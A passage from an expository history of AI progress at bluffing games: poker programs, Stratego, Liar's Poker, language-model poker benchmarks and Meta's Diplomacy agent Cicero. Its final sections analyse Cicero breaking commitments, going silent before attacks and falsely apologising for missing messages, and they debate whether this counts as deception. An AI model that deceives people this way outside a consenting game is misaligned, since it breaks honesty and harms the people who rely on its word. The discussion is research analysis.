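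Carnegie Mellon's next program, Libratus, used a safer method. It started from a plan for the whole game (its "blueprint"), which it had computed with CFR on an abstraction. When a hand reached the third betting round, or sometimes sooner, Libratus did the following:

1. It used the blueprint to estimate how much each hand that the opponent might hold was worth at that point.
2. It set up a side game in which the opponent, with each of these hands, could either play on or take the estimated amount and stop.
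3. It solved the side game in much finer detail than the blueprint and played the solution.

If the new strategy let one of the opponent's hands earn more than before, the opponent would choose to play on with that hand, so the solution has to hold every such hand to roughly its old value or less. Brown and Sandholm prove that if the estimates of these values are off by at most Δ, the resulting strategy is at most 2Δ more exploitable than the least exploitable strategy that changes only these late parts of the game. Libratus also solved a new side game whenever the opponent bet an amount missing from its blueprint, instead of rounding $101 to $100, for example. Another part of the program recorded the bet sizes the human players used and added the missing ones to the blueprint, closing gaps that the humans had begun to probe.

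Safe methods of this sort had existed for three years, but programs that used them lost to programs that used unsafe ones. The earlier safe methods relied on upper limits for each opposing hand's value, which made the programs play too cautiously. Libratus used estimates of those values instead.

Moravčík and colleagues independently developed a similar idea. Their program, DeepStack, recalculated its strategy at every decision instead of storing a plan for the whole game. It looked only a few actions ahead and used a neural network to estimate what each hand would be worth beyond that point. To train the main network, they generated and solved 10 million random situations with four shared cards showing. Each recalculation covered about 10^7 decision points and took less than five seconds on a single graphics card.

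DeepStack played first, from 7 November to 12 December 2016. After AIVAT's correction for luck, it beat its 33 opponents by 48.6 bb/100. It beat ten of the 11 who finished their 3,000 hands by statistically significant margins, and the eleventh lost by an estimated 7 bb/100, which could have been luck. The opponents described themselves as professionals, but they were a weak test of expert level because only the top three finishers won prizes, so anyone well behind had little reason to concentrate.

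Libratus played four of the best specialists in two-player no-limit from 11 to 30 January 2017, over 120,000 hands, for a prize pool of $200,000. It won by 14.7 bb/100, with a significance level of 99.98%, and Carnegie Mellon University announced that it beat each of the four individually. The margin is less than a third of DeepStack's, but Libratus faced much stronger players, who had nearly three weeks to look for weaknesses. January 2017 is therefore the better date for proven superiority in the two-player game. Libratus won partly with overbets (bets larger than the pot), which were not part of top-level human play at the time, according to *AI Finds A Way* (2026). The arithmetic of the one-bet game favours such bets, so experts had apparently been winning less than they could have.

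Carnegie Mellon's programs lost to specialists by about 9 big blinds per 100 hands in the first match and won by about 15 in the second. Faster hardware may have helped, but the decisive change was a new method for solving the later part of a hand. Two groups developed similar methods independently and finished their matches within seven weeks of each other, which suggests that programs would have beaten specialists at about the same time even if either group had failed.

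### Six players

With more than two players, a Nash equilibrium no longer protects the person playing it. Brown and Sandholm's example is the Lemonade Stand Game, in which each player picks a spot on a ring and wants to be as far as possible from the others. Any evenly spaced arrangement is an equilibrium, and there are infinitely many. If each player picks their spot from a different equilibrium, the players probably won't be evenly spaced, and some would have done better elsewhere.

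Brown and Sandholm dropped the goal of equilibrium for Pluribus, their six-player program, and aimed to beat good players. They computed a blueprint in eight days on one server by self-play with CFR, which is not guaranteed to reach equilibrium with six players. During a hand, Pluribus searched a few steps ahead. The search allowed for opponents who might change their approach by letting each continue with any of four strategies, as Kahn (2019) explains in *A New A.I. Is Running the Table Against Poker Pros*. Pluribus did not study its opponents and played a fixed strategy throughout.

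In the main test of Pluribus, reported in July 2019, one copy of the program played 10,000 hands over 12 days against five professionals at a time, drawn from a group of 13 who had each won more than $1 million at poker. Pluribus won 4.8 bb/100 after AIVAT's corrections, with a standard error of 2.5. Facebook, which developed it with Carnegie Mellon, said that professionals consider this a decisive margin, but the 95% confidence interval, −0.1 to 9.7 bb/100, just includes a tie. The interval does exclude any deficit that experts would care about, which is enough to establish expert level. Carnegie Mellon reports that in a second experiment Darren Elias and Chris Ferguson, both winners of major titles, each played 5,000 hands against five copies of Pluribus and lost. Together the two experiments make superiority likely, though less certain than for Libratus.

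### How long the climb took

The length of the interval depends on which programs mark its ends.

| Form of hold'em | Start | End | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit | Orac at the World Series, 1984 | Polaris beats six professionals, 2008 | 24 years |
| Limit | Loki, 1997 | Polaris beats six professionals, 2008 | 11 years |
| Limit | Loki, 1997 | Cepheus, 2015 | 18 years |
| No-limit, two players | Orac at the World Series, 1984 | Libratus, 2017 | about 33 years |
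| No-limit, two players | Loki (limit), 1997 | Libratus, 2017 | about 20 years |
| No-limit, two players | Claudico loses, 2015 | Libratus, 2017 | 20 months |
| No-limit, six players | Loki (limit), 1997 | Pluribus, 2019 | 22 years |

Ellis estimates that limit hold'em programs took over 14 years to get from the first attempt, which he dates to before 1983, to above-average play in 1997, and another 18 years to reach superhuman play in 2015. The 18-year figure spans two different games, because Loki faced several opponents and Cepheus only one. It also ends when the game was solved, which is a stricter standard than beating professionals.

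Loki is the safer starting point for measuring the time from novice to expert, even though it already played a little better than a novice. Starting there gives at least 11 years for limit hold'em and about 20 for two-player no-limit. Starting from Orac adds 13 years, but Ellis's history lists no other notable program in that period, so the extra time may reflect a lack of interest more than the difficulty of the problem.

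The last stretch, from losing to experts to beating them, was much shorter in both forms of the game. Polaris took about a year to go from a narrow defeat to a victory, and no-limit programs took 20 months. The short distance between those two levels may be part of the reason, but progress near the top also seems to have been faster than average. No-limit results improved by about 24 bb/100 in 20 months, or 14 a year. At that pace, a program could go from folding every hand, which loses 75 bb/100, to breaking even with specialists in a little over five years, and no-limit programs took far longer than that. The comparison is rough because it rests on two matches against different teams.

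Match results gave little warning that programs were about to overtake experts. In early 2015 the best evidence was that specialists could still beat the leading no-limit program, and by the end of January 2017 they no longer could. The warning signs were technical, since researchers had already used CFR to solve the limit game and papers on safe subgame solving had been in print for years.

### Two checks: Stratego and Liar's Poker

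Other bluffing games can show whether poker's slow progress and quick finish are typical. In Stratego, two players secretly arrange 40 pieces each and try to capture the other's flag. A piece's rank stays hidden until it fights, so players can bluff by moving a weak piece as if it were strong. Hold'em has 1,326 possible two-card hands, while each Stratego player can arrange the pieces in more than 10^33 ways, according to *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025). Methods that track every possible hidden hand, as Libratus and DeepStack did, are infeasible at that scale.

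For years Stratego programs stayed at the level of a human amateur. One of them, Probe, won the computer world championship in 2007, 2008 and 2010. Then Perolat and colleagues at DeepMind built DeepNash, which beat Probe in all 30 of their games. DeepNash replaced CFR's tables with a neural network and used a different method to damp swings like those in the 200-chip example. During self-play, the method penalises a player for straying from a reference strategy, so that play settles. The settled strategy becomes the new reference, and each repetition brings play closer to equilibrium.

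In two weeks of April 2022, DeepNash won 42 of 50 ranked games against strong players on Gravon, the largest online Stratego site, and took third place in the site's all-time ranking. In one game it used a Scout, which ranks 2, to chase the opponent's 8 as though the Scout were a 10. The opponent brought up the Spy, the one movable piece that can defeat a 10 by attacking it, and lost it to the Scout. DeepNash has no explicit model of its opponent, and Perolat and colleagues say they use words like "bluffing" for convenience, because a human observer would naturally describe the moves that way.

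DeepNash reached expert level but did not overtake the best players. Its successor, Ataraxos, overtook them in 2025. Sokota and colleagues arranged 20 games over three weeks against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion, and told him that the program would not adapt to him. Ataraxos won 15, lost one and drew four. At the world championship that August, it won 38 of 40 games against attendees. Training Ataraxos cost about 1/500 as much in computing as training DeepNash.

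If Probe's first title in 2007 marks amateur level, Stratego took 15 years to reach expert level and 18 to reach proven superiority. The 15 years fall between poker's 11 and 20. Going from expert level to beating the champion took a little over three years, longer than in poker but short compared with the 15 years before it. Research interest was uneven here too, and researchers compared the early programs with human amateurs, which is a vague standard.

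Liar's Poker is a bidding game that Wall Street traders made famous in the 1980s. Each player holds a row of secret digits, traditionally the serial number of a dollar bill, and players take turns making higher and higher claims about how often some digit appears across all the hands. Once everyone else has challenged a claim, the bidder can either have the digits counted or make one further, higher bid, which creates extra room for bluffing. Everyone stays involved until the end, unlike in hold'em, where most players fold early.

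In *Beyond Reasoning*, Dewey, Botyánszki and colleagues (2025) trained a program named Solly to play small versions of the game and tested it against seven veterans of the Wall Street games. In two-player games, Solly won 48 of 100 hands with three digits each and 55 of 100 with five. Against two humans at once, with three digits each, it won 54 of 100. It used the extra bid in about 33% of the three-player hands, compared with about 8% for each human. Experienced players had long thought it wrong to use the extra bid that often.

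An earlier version of the paper, *Outbidding and Outbluffing Elite Humans*, appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026. Both that version and the current one claim that Solly plays at an elite human level, but the tests are too small to prove it. A result of 48% over 100 hands is compatible with a true rate from about 38% to 58%, and Dewey and colleagues acknowledge that the three-player result does not differ significantly from an even contest. In each two-player test, five veterans played only 20 hands each, which gave them little time to find a weakness. Solly did have a weakness, since a program that Dewey and colleagues trained specifically to beat it won 56% of 1,000 hands in the smallest game. Solly is probably competitive with very good players in these reduced versions, but the full game, with eight digits each, has not been tested.

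Liar's Poker has no measurable interval between novice and expert programs, because Dewey and colleagues know of no published program for it before their own. That first program adapted DeepNash's training method, used small networks and modest computing power, and could already compete with veterans. Sokota and colleagues likewise used the techniques behind Ataraxos to beat top players at a faster variant of Stratego and the best existing programs at the Chinese card game *dou dizhu*. Poker researchers spent much of their 20 or 30 years inventing methods that later projects could reuse. When researchers take up a bluffing game now, their programs may improve too quickly for anyone to publish a weak one.

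## Dating poker again: general language models from 2023 to 2026

General language models provide a second measure, starting in 2023, of how fast AI improves at poker. They play from a prompt, without the regret tables and poker self-play behind Libratus. The two measures aren't fully independent. *PokerSkill* points out that the text these models learn from includes strategy books, forum discussions and the output of solvers, programs that compute near-equilibrium play. GPT-4 therefore started with written advice that nobody had in 1997, some of it produced by successors of the early poker programs.

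### The GTO Wizard Benchmark

The most informative results come from Provost and colleagues, who published their benchmark in March 2026. Each model played 5,000 hands of two-player no-limit hold'em against GTO Wizard AI, a program that plays close to equilibrium. Both players began every hand with 200 big blinds. The model received a text description of its cards and the betting so far, and replied with an action and a sentence or two of explanation, without a calculator or solver. Provost and colleagues also tested four mechanical players, such as one that always folds, and used AIVAT to correct for luck. All results below are in big blinds per 100 hands.

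| Player | Luck-adjusted result (± standard error) | Result in actual chips |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3, extra-high reasoning | −16.0 ± 3.0 | −26.3 |
| GPT-5.4, extra-high reasoning | −17.8 ± 3.7 | +29.1 |
| GPT-5.3, high reasoning | −18.2 ± 3.9 | −22.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −20.4 ± 4.4 | +20.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −22.3 ± 5.1 | −12.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −30.1 ± 3.9 | −44.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −30.8 ± 2.3 | −30.4 |
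| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −39.2 ± 4.9 | −24.7 |
| Kimi K2.5 | −41.4 ± 6.4 | −53.2 |
| GPT-5.4, no reasoning | −57.5 ± 6.9 | −54.9 |
| Grok 4, high reasoning | −60.0 ± 7.7 | −85.7 |
| Always folds | −64.6 ± 1.7 | −63.1 |
| GPT-4o | −64.9 ± 7.6 | −58.7 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini, no reasoning | −107.9 ± 9.1 | −159.1 |
| GPT-4 | −136.2 ± 13.1 | −173.1 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | −189.7 ± 15.3 | −190.2 |
| Always checks or calls | −241.1 ± 13.4 | −269.3 |
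| Acts at random | −284.9 ± 15.1 | −301.7 |
| Always bets everything | −380.6 ± 2.2 | −332.4 |

The last column shows why the AIVAT correction matters. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 both finished with more chips than a superhuman program, so without the correction someone might have announced that language models had overtaken it.

GPT-4 lost about twice as fast as a player who folds every hand. GPT-4o did about as well as folding every hand (its loss is 64.9 in the main results and 60.9 in the detailed ones). Always folding loses less here than the theoretical 75, presumably because GTO Wizard AI sometimes folds first.

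Much of the later improvement seems to come from letting models reason at length before they act. GPT-5.4 lost 57.5 bb/100 without reasoning, which is hard to distinguish from GPT-4o's result, and 17.8 with extra-high reasoning. But moving GPT-5.3 from high to extra-high reasoning reduced its loss by only about 2 bb/100, which could be chance, and raised the cost of its 5,000 hands from $288 to $1,041.

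### How fast the loss halved

Provost and colleagues count 33 months between GPT-4 and GPT-5.3. Over that time the loss fell from 136.2 to 16.0, so the number of halvings is

log₂(136.2/16.0) ≈ 3.1,

and the loss halved about every 33/3.1 ≈ 10.7 months. The standard errors in the table allow anything from about 9 to 13 months. At 10.7 months per halving, the loss would fall to 5 bb/100, a strong professional's usual edge, about 18 months after GPT-5.3.

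That extrapolation is weak. It joins the worst early result to the best late one, both from OpenAI, and other developers' models improved more slowly. Google's models went from 39.2 with Gemini 2.5 Pro to 30.8 with Gemini 3.1 Pro, which did no better than Gemini 3 Pro. The early gains also came from removing gross blunders and introducing long reasoning, each of which can happen only once. Provost and colleagues give no result for human experts against the same program, so these figures don't show how small a loss would amount to expert play.

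Later results don't settle whether the trend continued. In April and May 2026, *PokerSkill* tested two newer models against the same opponent with a plain prompt. GPT-5.5 lost 13.2 bb/100 and Claude Opus 4.7 lost 17.0. The trend predicts a loss of about 14 two months after the benchmark, but GPT-5.5's result is also compatible with no improvement since GPT-5.3.

### Comparing the models with people and older programs

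GPT-5.3's loss of 16 bb/100 to GTO Wizard AI doesn't show that it plays about as well as the professionals who lost to Libratus by 14.7 in 2017, because the opponents were different programs, nine years apart, and the two matches handled luck differently. If GTO Wizard AI is stronger than Libratus, losing 16 to it would take more skill. On the other hand, Libratus repaired its weaknesses during the match, while GTO Wizard AI doesn't adjust to its opponent. Comparing losses this way would also rank Kimi K2.5, which lost 41.4, above the self-described professionals who lost 48.6 to DeepStack, and few poker players would accept that ranking without seeing them play each other.

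Provost and colleagues are more cautious. They write that models are progressing toward professional level but remain far below their program.

Slumbot may be a better comparison. It won the last Annual Computer Poker Competition in 2018, and lost to GTO Wizard AI by 19.4 bb/100 over 150,000 hands in 2022. On these figures, the best general models of early 2026 are close to a leading specialised program from eight years earlier. This comparison has problems too, because Slumbot's result has no AIVAT correction and GTO Wizard AI may have changed since 2022. Slumbot also plans for a limited set of bet sizes, so it may lose chips to unusual bets that a language model would handle sensibly.

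### What the models get wrong

Some of the losses come from misreading cards. GPT-5.3 does this in about 2% of hands, mostly by confusing suits. Dealt the queen of diamonds and the nine of spades, it described them as suited, meaning of the same suit, which makes a flush more likely. Such mistakes usually begin before the first shared cards appear and persist through the hand. GPT-4 made worse mistakes, such as writing that both players had five of a kind when three of the shared cards were fives, although a deck has only four fives.

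Other faults concern bluffing more directly. When GPT-5.3 faces a raise before the shared cards are dealt, it re-raises with only its very best hands and calls with almost all the others. An observant opponent can therefore fold to its re-raises, just as the caller in the one-bet game folds to a bettor who never bluffs. The models also mix their actions too little. Provost and colleagues find that the models seem to look for the best action with the cards they hold, without considering which other hands they would play the same way. As a result, their bets reveal too much about their cards.

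The benchmark barely penalises these faults, because its program never adjusts to exploit them. In the one-bet game, for example, suppose the caller always calls half of all pot-sized bets, as equilibrium requires. Bluffs then break even, so a bettor who never bluffs averages 0.75P, the same as one who bluffs at the right rate. The average for the bettor who never bluffs drops to 0.5P only if the caller notices the missing bluffs and starts folding to every bet.

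A small loss on this benchmark is therefore much stronger evidence of sound play in general than of skill at bluffing. The same models would probably lose faster against specialists who had weeks to study them.

### Reasoning that doesn't lead to the action

Language models explain their decisions, so researchers can check whether the explanation fits the play. *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?* (Lin, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes a "knowing–doing gap". In one hand, the small model Qwen2.5-3B correctly reasoned that its unsuited ten and three were weak and that it should fold, but then raised.

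The gap between the models' reasoning and their actions was smaller than their other problems. Lin and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini grade 20 explanations from each of five models on a scale from 0 to 2. Scores for whether the action matched the reasoning ranged from 1.53 to 1.88, while scores for getting the facts right ranged from 0.18 to 1.73. GPT-4o, for example, considered an unsuited king and ten a weak hand, although that hand wins about 60% of the time. The grades are only a rough guide, since GPT-4.1-mini was one of the five models and gave itself the highest mark for facts. The games were also simpler than no-limit hold'em, and each model played only 100 hands against each opponent.

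Lin and colleagues then tried to correct these faults through training. They fine-tuned a model on about 5,000 examples of professional-style reasoning, with actions supplied by a solver, and then used reinforcement learning that rewarded low regret. The model's explanations sounded more expert, but its play remained inaccurate. It played well only after they taught it to call a solver during the hand.

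*Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026) locates the gap more precisely, between an agent's reasoning and its stated decision. In the paper's poker tests, agents almost always carried out the decision they stated. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) finds a related problem in three families of open-weight models. The researchers used the models' internal activity to estimate their beliefs about hidden information, and found that the models didn't reliably turn those beliefs into good actions in a small version of poker or in two other kinds of game.

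These findings make it harder to show that a model bluffed on purpose. Under the stricter definition of strategic deception, a system must have chosen its action because the action would mislead someone. If a model's decision doesn't follow from its written reasoning, a transcript that mentions bluffing is poor evidence that the model chose its action for that reason.

### Tournaments among models

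Several groups have instead had language models play one another. *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest such test, which Google's Kaggle platform ran with ten models available in February 2026. Each of the 45 pairs played 20,000 hands of two-player no-limit hold'em, for a total of 900,000, and played every deal twice with the seats swapped. To encourage the models to adapt, the organisers revealed both players' cards after each hand and supplied a record of earlier hands, in blocks of 100.

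| Model | bb/100 |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | +46.6 |
| o3 | +29.7 |
| Grok 4 | +27.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | +17.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +12.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | +5.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | −10.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −15.2 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning | −19.2 |
| GPT-5 mini | −94.9 |

GPT-5.2's margin is about nine times a strong professional's usual edge, but it can't show professional-level play because, like an Elo rating, it only compares the model with its peers. GPT-5 mini accounts for about two thirds of the total losses, and would have lost less by folding every hand. Grok 4 finished third largely by winning heavily against weak opponents, and had a winning record in only three of its nine pairings.

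Grok 4 won 27.1 bb/100 against other models in Game Arena but lost 60.0 bb/100 to GTO Wizard AI, hardly better than folding every hand. The conditions differed somewhat, since players in Game Arena started each hand with 100 big blinds instead of 200. Even so, the results suggest that a model can beat other models by a wide margin and still play poorly against a sound opponent.

A model may still need some skill at reading its peers to beat them. GPT-5 mini, which lost the most overall, won 65% of its matches against Gemini 3 Pro. It raised with 98% of its hands from the small blind, and Gemini 3 Pro folded to 44% of such raises from all its opponents, which may explain the result. GPT-5 mini's losses to other models suggest that it raised against everyone rather than noticing that Gemini 3 Pro often folded.

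Two earlier tournaments had the same limitation. In PokerBattle, an online event in 2025, nine models played about 3,800 hands. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues describe it as early evidence that larger models and better reasoners do better at poker. If luck mattered as much as it does in two-player no-limit, the margin of error over 3,800 hands would be about 41 bb/100, enough to reorder much of a ranking. Vals AI's *Poker Agent* (2025) had 17 models play 20,000 hands at tables of ten, and GPT-5.2 again came first. GPT-5.1 ranked seven places below its predecessor, GPT-5, so newer versions don't always play better.

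### Rulebooks, solvers and professionals

Language models can play poker much better with help than from a plain prompt. In *PokerSkill*, ordinary code identifies the type of hand, the pattern of shared cards and the betting so far. It then retrieves the relevant advice from a library, written by experienced players, that covers about 60 betting situations and 23 classes of hand. The code also limits how often the model can bet or call with a hand of a given strength, and the model chooses among the remaining options.

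This reduced GPT-5.5's loss from 13.2 to 5.7 bb/100, and Claude Opus 4.7's from 17.0 to 8.7. *PokerSkill* calls the result expert-level play, but its tests included no human opponents, and the fixed opponent it used can't exploit predictable bluffing. Much of the skill comes from the library. A program with no language model, which always took the first option the library's rules allowed, lost 13.2 bb/100, the same as GPT-5.5 without the library. The combined system is better classed with specialised programs, since people built its rules for this one game.

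In June 2026, dev.fun (2026), a company that runs tournaments for AI agents, announced a final between the best AI entrants and the poker professionals Tom Dwan and Daniel Cates. Here too, even a clear win over both men would be weak evidence about what a language model can do with only a prompt, because entrants could use solvers.

### An interval with no end date yet

GPT-4 could play legally in 2023, but it lost more than a player who always folds, so it was hardly at weak human level. Gemini 2.5 Pro, from 2025, is the oldest model in the benchmark that did clearly better than folding. By May 2026, general models had spent about three years between weak human and expert play if we count from GPT-4, and little more than one if we count from Gemini 2.5 Pro. No model playing from a prompt has yet matched experts in a sound test. Specialised programs took about 20 years to get from Loki to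 Libratus, so general models would have to stay below expert level until the 2040s to be as slow.

It may be hard to tell when general language models reach expert play. In a match between a person and a language model, AIVAT can usually correct only for the cards, so detecting an edge of 5 bb/100 would take roughly 175,000 hands. GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting averaged almost eight minutes a hand in Provost and colleagues' test. At that pace, the match would take two and a half years of nonstop play. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 40 seconds a hand, so four professionals sharing the match would each have to play for about 480 hours, or twelve full working weeks. By then, the model's developer might well have released a successor.

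## Dating Diplomacy: moves and messages timed separately

A Diplomacy player can do well by choosing good moves, by talking other players into helping, or both, and the final score doesn't show which mattered. The two skills therefore need separate dates. Specialised programs were choosing moves at expert level by 2022. In 2024, researchers measured the best-known program's messages separately and found that its attempts to persuade people succeeded about half as often as human players' attempts.

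### Moves, from Diplomat to Diplodocus

Sarit Kraus and Daniel Lehmann published an early Diplomacy program, Diplomat, in 1988. In 2002 the Diplomacy AI Development Environment (DAIDE) introduced a fixed message format that let programs propose alliances and moves without writing English. Albert, from 2009, was one of several programs that used it. These dates don't indicate how well the programs played.

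Later programs learned from records of human games. DipNet (2019) imitated human players. The title of SearchBot's 2021 paper claims human-level performance, and Meta's Diplodocus followed in October 2022. All three play no-press Diplomacy, so their results cover only moves.

Self-play had been enough for poker, but a Diplomacy player needs allies, and copies of one program can settle on habits that people don't share. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) reports that one program became superhuman at two-player versions of Diplomacy through self-play but did poorly in games with several people. Meta's later programs also used self-play, but with a penalty for straying too far from human behaviour.

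Diplodocus could mislead people without sending messages. *AI Finds A Way* includes an account by Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who helped develop Cicero, Meta's program for the full game. In one no-press game, he played Austria and Diplodocus played Italy. Diplodocus moved into one of his home centres, which players often treat as an act of war. It then built two fleets and repeatedly supported his units where the support had no tactical use, which he read as an offer of alliance. When he began to cooperate and left himself a little open, Diplodocus immediately launched a crippling attack. The moves alone don't show whether the friendly ones were bait or whether the program changed its plan when the opening appeared.

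Zijlstra also took ideas from Diplodocus, such as retreating to easily defended areas instead of protecting his home centres. These ideas helped him match its results for a long time in one tournament. His account is good evidence that Diplodocus played at expert level, but it doesn't prove that the program was better than the best human players. *AI Finds A Way*, however, describes Meta's Diplomacy programs as superhuman.

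### How Cicero turns plans into messages

Cicero has a planner that chooses moves and a language model that writes messages to suit them. During each negotiation period it works through these steps:

1. An imitation model, trained on human games, predicts what each player will do, given the board and the conversations so far.
2. The planner adjusts these predictions to allow for each player's interests, then picks the move that does best against them.
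3. The planner also picks a move for the person Cicero is writing to. From the moves that this person seems likely to make, it takes the one that would help Cicero most.
4. The language model writes candidate messages that fit the two chosen moves, which Bakhtin and colleagues call "intents".
5. Filters discard the poor candidates, and Cicero sends one of the rest or stays silent.

Cicero repeats the planning whenever it sends or receives a message. When the turn ends, it plays whatever it planned last.

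The second step matters because other players may be lying. Cicero doesn't classify messages as true or false. Instead, the planner assumes that each player chooses a mixture of moves π to maximise

U(π) = u(π) − λ × D(π, τ),

where u(π) is how much the mixture is worth to that player, τ is the imitation model's prediction, and D (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far π departs from τ. The planner approaches the solution over many rounds, giving each move a weight proportional to τ × exp(value/λ).

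For example, suppose the imitation model gives an ally an 80% chance of keeping a promise and a 20% chance of attacking, and attacking is worth 0.1 more to the ally than keeping the promise. With λ = 1, the chance of an attack rises only to about 22%. With λ = 0.1 it is about 40%, and with λ = 0.01 an attack is almost certain. Cicero can therefore discount a friendly message from someone who would gain a lot by breaking their word, without checking whether the message is a lie.

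The language model was fairly small, with 2.7 billion parameters. Bakhtin and colleagues trained it on 12.9 million messages from 40,408 human games, after labelling each message with the moves it implied. They couldn't use players' later orders as the labels because some players had lied, so the labels came from a separate model trained only on cases in which the players appeared to be truthful. Experts then rated unfiltered messages for 126 situations. They judged 93% of Cicero's messages consistent with its planned moves, compared with 76% for a version that saw neither the plan nor the board, but they rated only 37% of Cicero's as notably good by the standard of an average player.

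One group of filters caught 83% of nonsense messages in a test. Another caught 65% of messages that contradicted Cicero's plan. A third estimates how each message would change the other players' behaviour and discards any that would make Cicero's planned move less valuable. Without this last filter, Cicero might tell a neighbour which territory it was about to attack.

### Cicero in the league

Cicero played 40 games in an online league between 19 August and 13 October 2022, against 82 people who didn't know one of the players was a program. It scored 25.8% on average and its opponents 12.4%. An equal share among seven players would be 14.3%. It ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game, and second of the 19 who had played at least five. It also won an eight-game tournament with 21 participants.

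The estimate of Cicero's advantage is imprecise because it comes from only 40 games. If every game were all or nothing, the standard error would be √(0.258 × 0.742/40), or about 7 percentage points, which would put Cicero 1.7 standard errors above an equal share. Draws split the points and reduce the error, so the lead is probably real. Cicero's second place in a league of mixed strength supports the claim that it plays at expert level, but doesn't prove that it is better than human experts.

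The league allowed five minutes for each round of negotiation. Bakhtin and colleagues suspect that this time pressure helped to hide Cicero's mistakes, since people in a hurry make similar ones. No player wrote during a game that they suspected Cicero was a program, though one voiced a suspicion afterwards. The league score combines the effects of moves and messages, so we can't tell from it how much each contributed to Cicero's results.

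### Testing the messages separately

In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) first tested how much messages mattered when Cicero played itself. In each of 180 games, only three of the seven copies could send messages. The three sent either ordinary English, only messages about game actions, or random messages from old games between people. Messages about game actions helped most, gaining 0.2 supply centres over random ones (95% interval −0.5 to 0.9). Playing France instead of Russia, a mid-strength power, gained 2.8 centres.

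Messages therefore did little for Cicero among its own copies, though the interval includes a gain of almost one centre. They may matter more among people. Li, Ng and colleagues (2025) studied human games in *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* and found that players who discussed moves, built rapport or gave reasons tended to gain more centres that year. The correlations were weak, between 0.13 and 0.24, and a player in a strong position may have more to talk about. But eventual winners also used more of these tactics than losers who held the same number of centres.

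Wongkamjan and colleagues then ran 24 games between Cicero and people recruited from Diplomacy forums. Each game had two to four people, and copies of Cicero took the other places. The people knew that programs were playing. Before each negotiation they entered their planned moves. They also marked their own messages as true or false and flagged messages they received that they thought were lies.

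Cicero won 20 of the 24 games, but it held 99 of the 168 player seats, so it would have won about 14 if all players had been equally good. In that case, it would have had about a 1 in 100 chance of winning 20 or more. The result is strong evidence of Cicero's skill at choosing moves, though the win count alone makes that evidence look stronger than it is.

To measure the messages, Wongkamjan and colleagues trained a parser to extract the moves that a message promised or requested. They then used two definitions:

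- A broken commitment occurs when a player says they will make a move, or agrees to make it, and it is missing from their final orders.
- Persuasion occurs when one player suggests a move to another, who had not planned it before the negotiation but includes it in their final orders.

For Cicero's plans before negotiation, they used its logged intents.

| Sender and recipient | Broken commitments, share of messages | Persuasion, share of attempts that succeeded |
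|---|---|---|
| Person to person | 1.5% | 21.1% |
| Person to Cicero | 1.2% | 8.6% |
| Cicero to person | 0.8% | 10.9% |
| Cicero to Cicero | 0.6% | 7.0% |

The persuasion results are more reliable than those for broken commitments. In a check against human judgement, 81% of the software's persuasion flags were correct, but only 51% of its flags for broken commitments were. If the errors were equally common for people and for Cicero, people still broke commitments about twice as often as Cicero did. But the software compares specific moves, so it misses more general false promises. In one game, a person playing Italy agreed to an alliance with Cicero's Turkey in order to deceive it, and the software did not flag this. The rates are also shares of all messages, most of which may contain no commitment.

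People's own reports also show that they lied more to Cicero than to each other. They marked as lies 273 of their messages to Cicero (roughly 5%) and 45 of their messages to other people (roughly 2%). The recipients caught only five of those 45 lies. People suspected 14.4% of Cicero's messages of being lies but only 7.1% of each other's, although Cicero broke fewer commitments than people did.

This distrust also complicates the persuasion results. Players knew that some opponents were programs and became good at identifying them. Some players may have refused Cicero's suggestions because they came from a program, so part of the gap between 10.9% and 21.1% may reflect prejudice rather than poor messages. Cicero might have persuaded more people in the anonymous league, but players there didn't record their plans before negotiating.

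### Was Cicero honest?

Bakhtin and colleagues say that Cicero reached human-level play while being "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". They base this mainly on its design, since Cicero writes its messages to match the move it plans to make. Wongkamjan and colleagues found that Cicero broke its commitments at a low rate, which gives the claim some independent support. Park and colleagues, whose definition of deception doesn't require intent, accuse Cicero of premeditated deception, citing conversations from its games in which it made commitments that it then broke.

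Both sides can point to something real, because the design makes Cicero's messages match its plans only at the moment of writing. If a later message changes the plan, nothing obliges Cicero to tell the person it made a promise to. Its final choice of move does include a term that favours consistency with the conversation, but the term is small. Cicero picks the move with the highest

value + 0.003 × ln(τ),

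where τ is now the probability that a person would make that move after the same conversation. Suppose a person would keep a certain promise 99% of the time and break it 1% of the time. Breaking it then costs Cicero 0.003 × ln(99), or about 0.014. If an outright win is worth 1, Cicero will break the promise for any gain larger than 1.4% of a win.

Cicero's promises about later turns are even less connected to its planning, because the planner chooses intents only for the current turn. A model that imitates people supplies the moves for future turns. When Cicero offers an alliance for next year, it may be repeating what people tend to say in that position, with no plan to keep or break the promise.

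Cicero can also mislead people by saying nothing. Zijlstra recalls that it often stopped writing to a player once it had decided to attack them or do something that would annoy them. The filter had rejected every candidate message because each was honest about the plan, which would have hurt Cicero's position. On the next turn, Cicero would quite often apologise and say it hadn't seen the player's message in time. By then it had a better position, and players often accepted the excuse and kept working with it. The trick worked less well the second time on the same person.

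The excuse was untrue, so "largely honest" is too generous if it covers everything Cicero wrote. Zijlstra presumes that Cicero picked up the phrase from its training data, where people often use it after a silence. If so, the excuse was a false statement that brought an advantage, which meets Park and colleagues' definition of deception, but it was not a planned lie.

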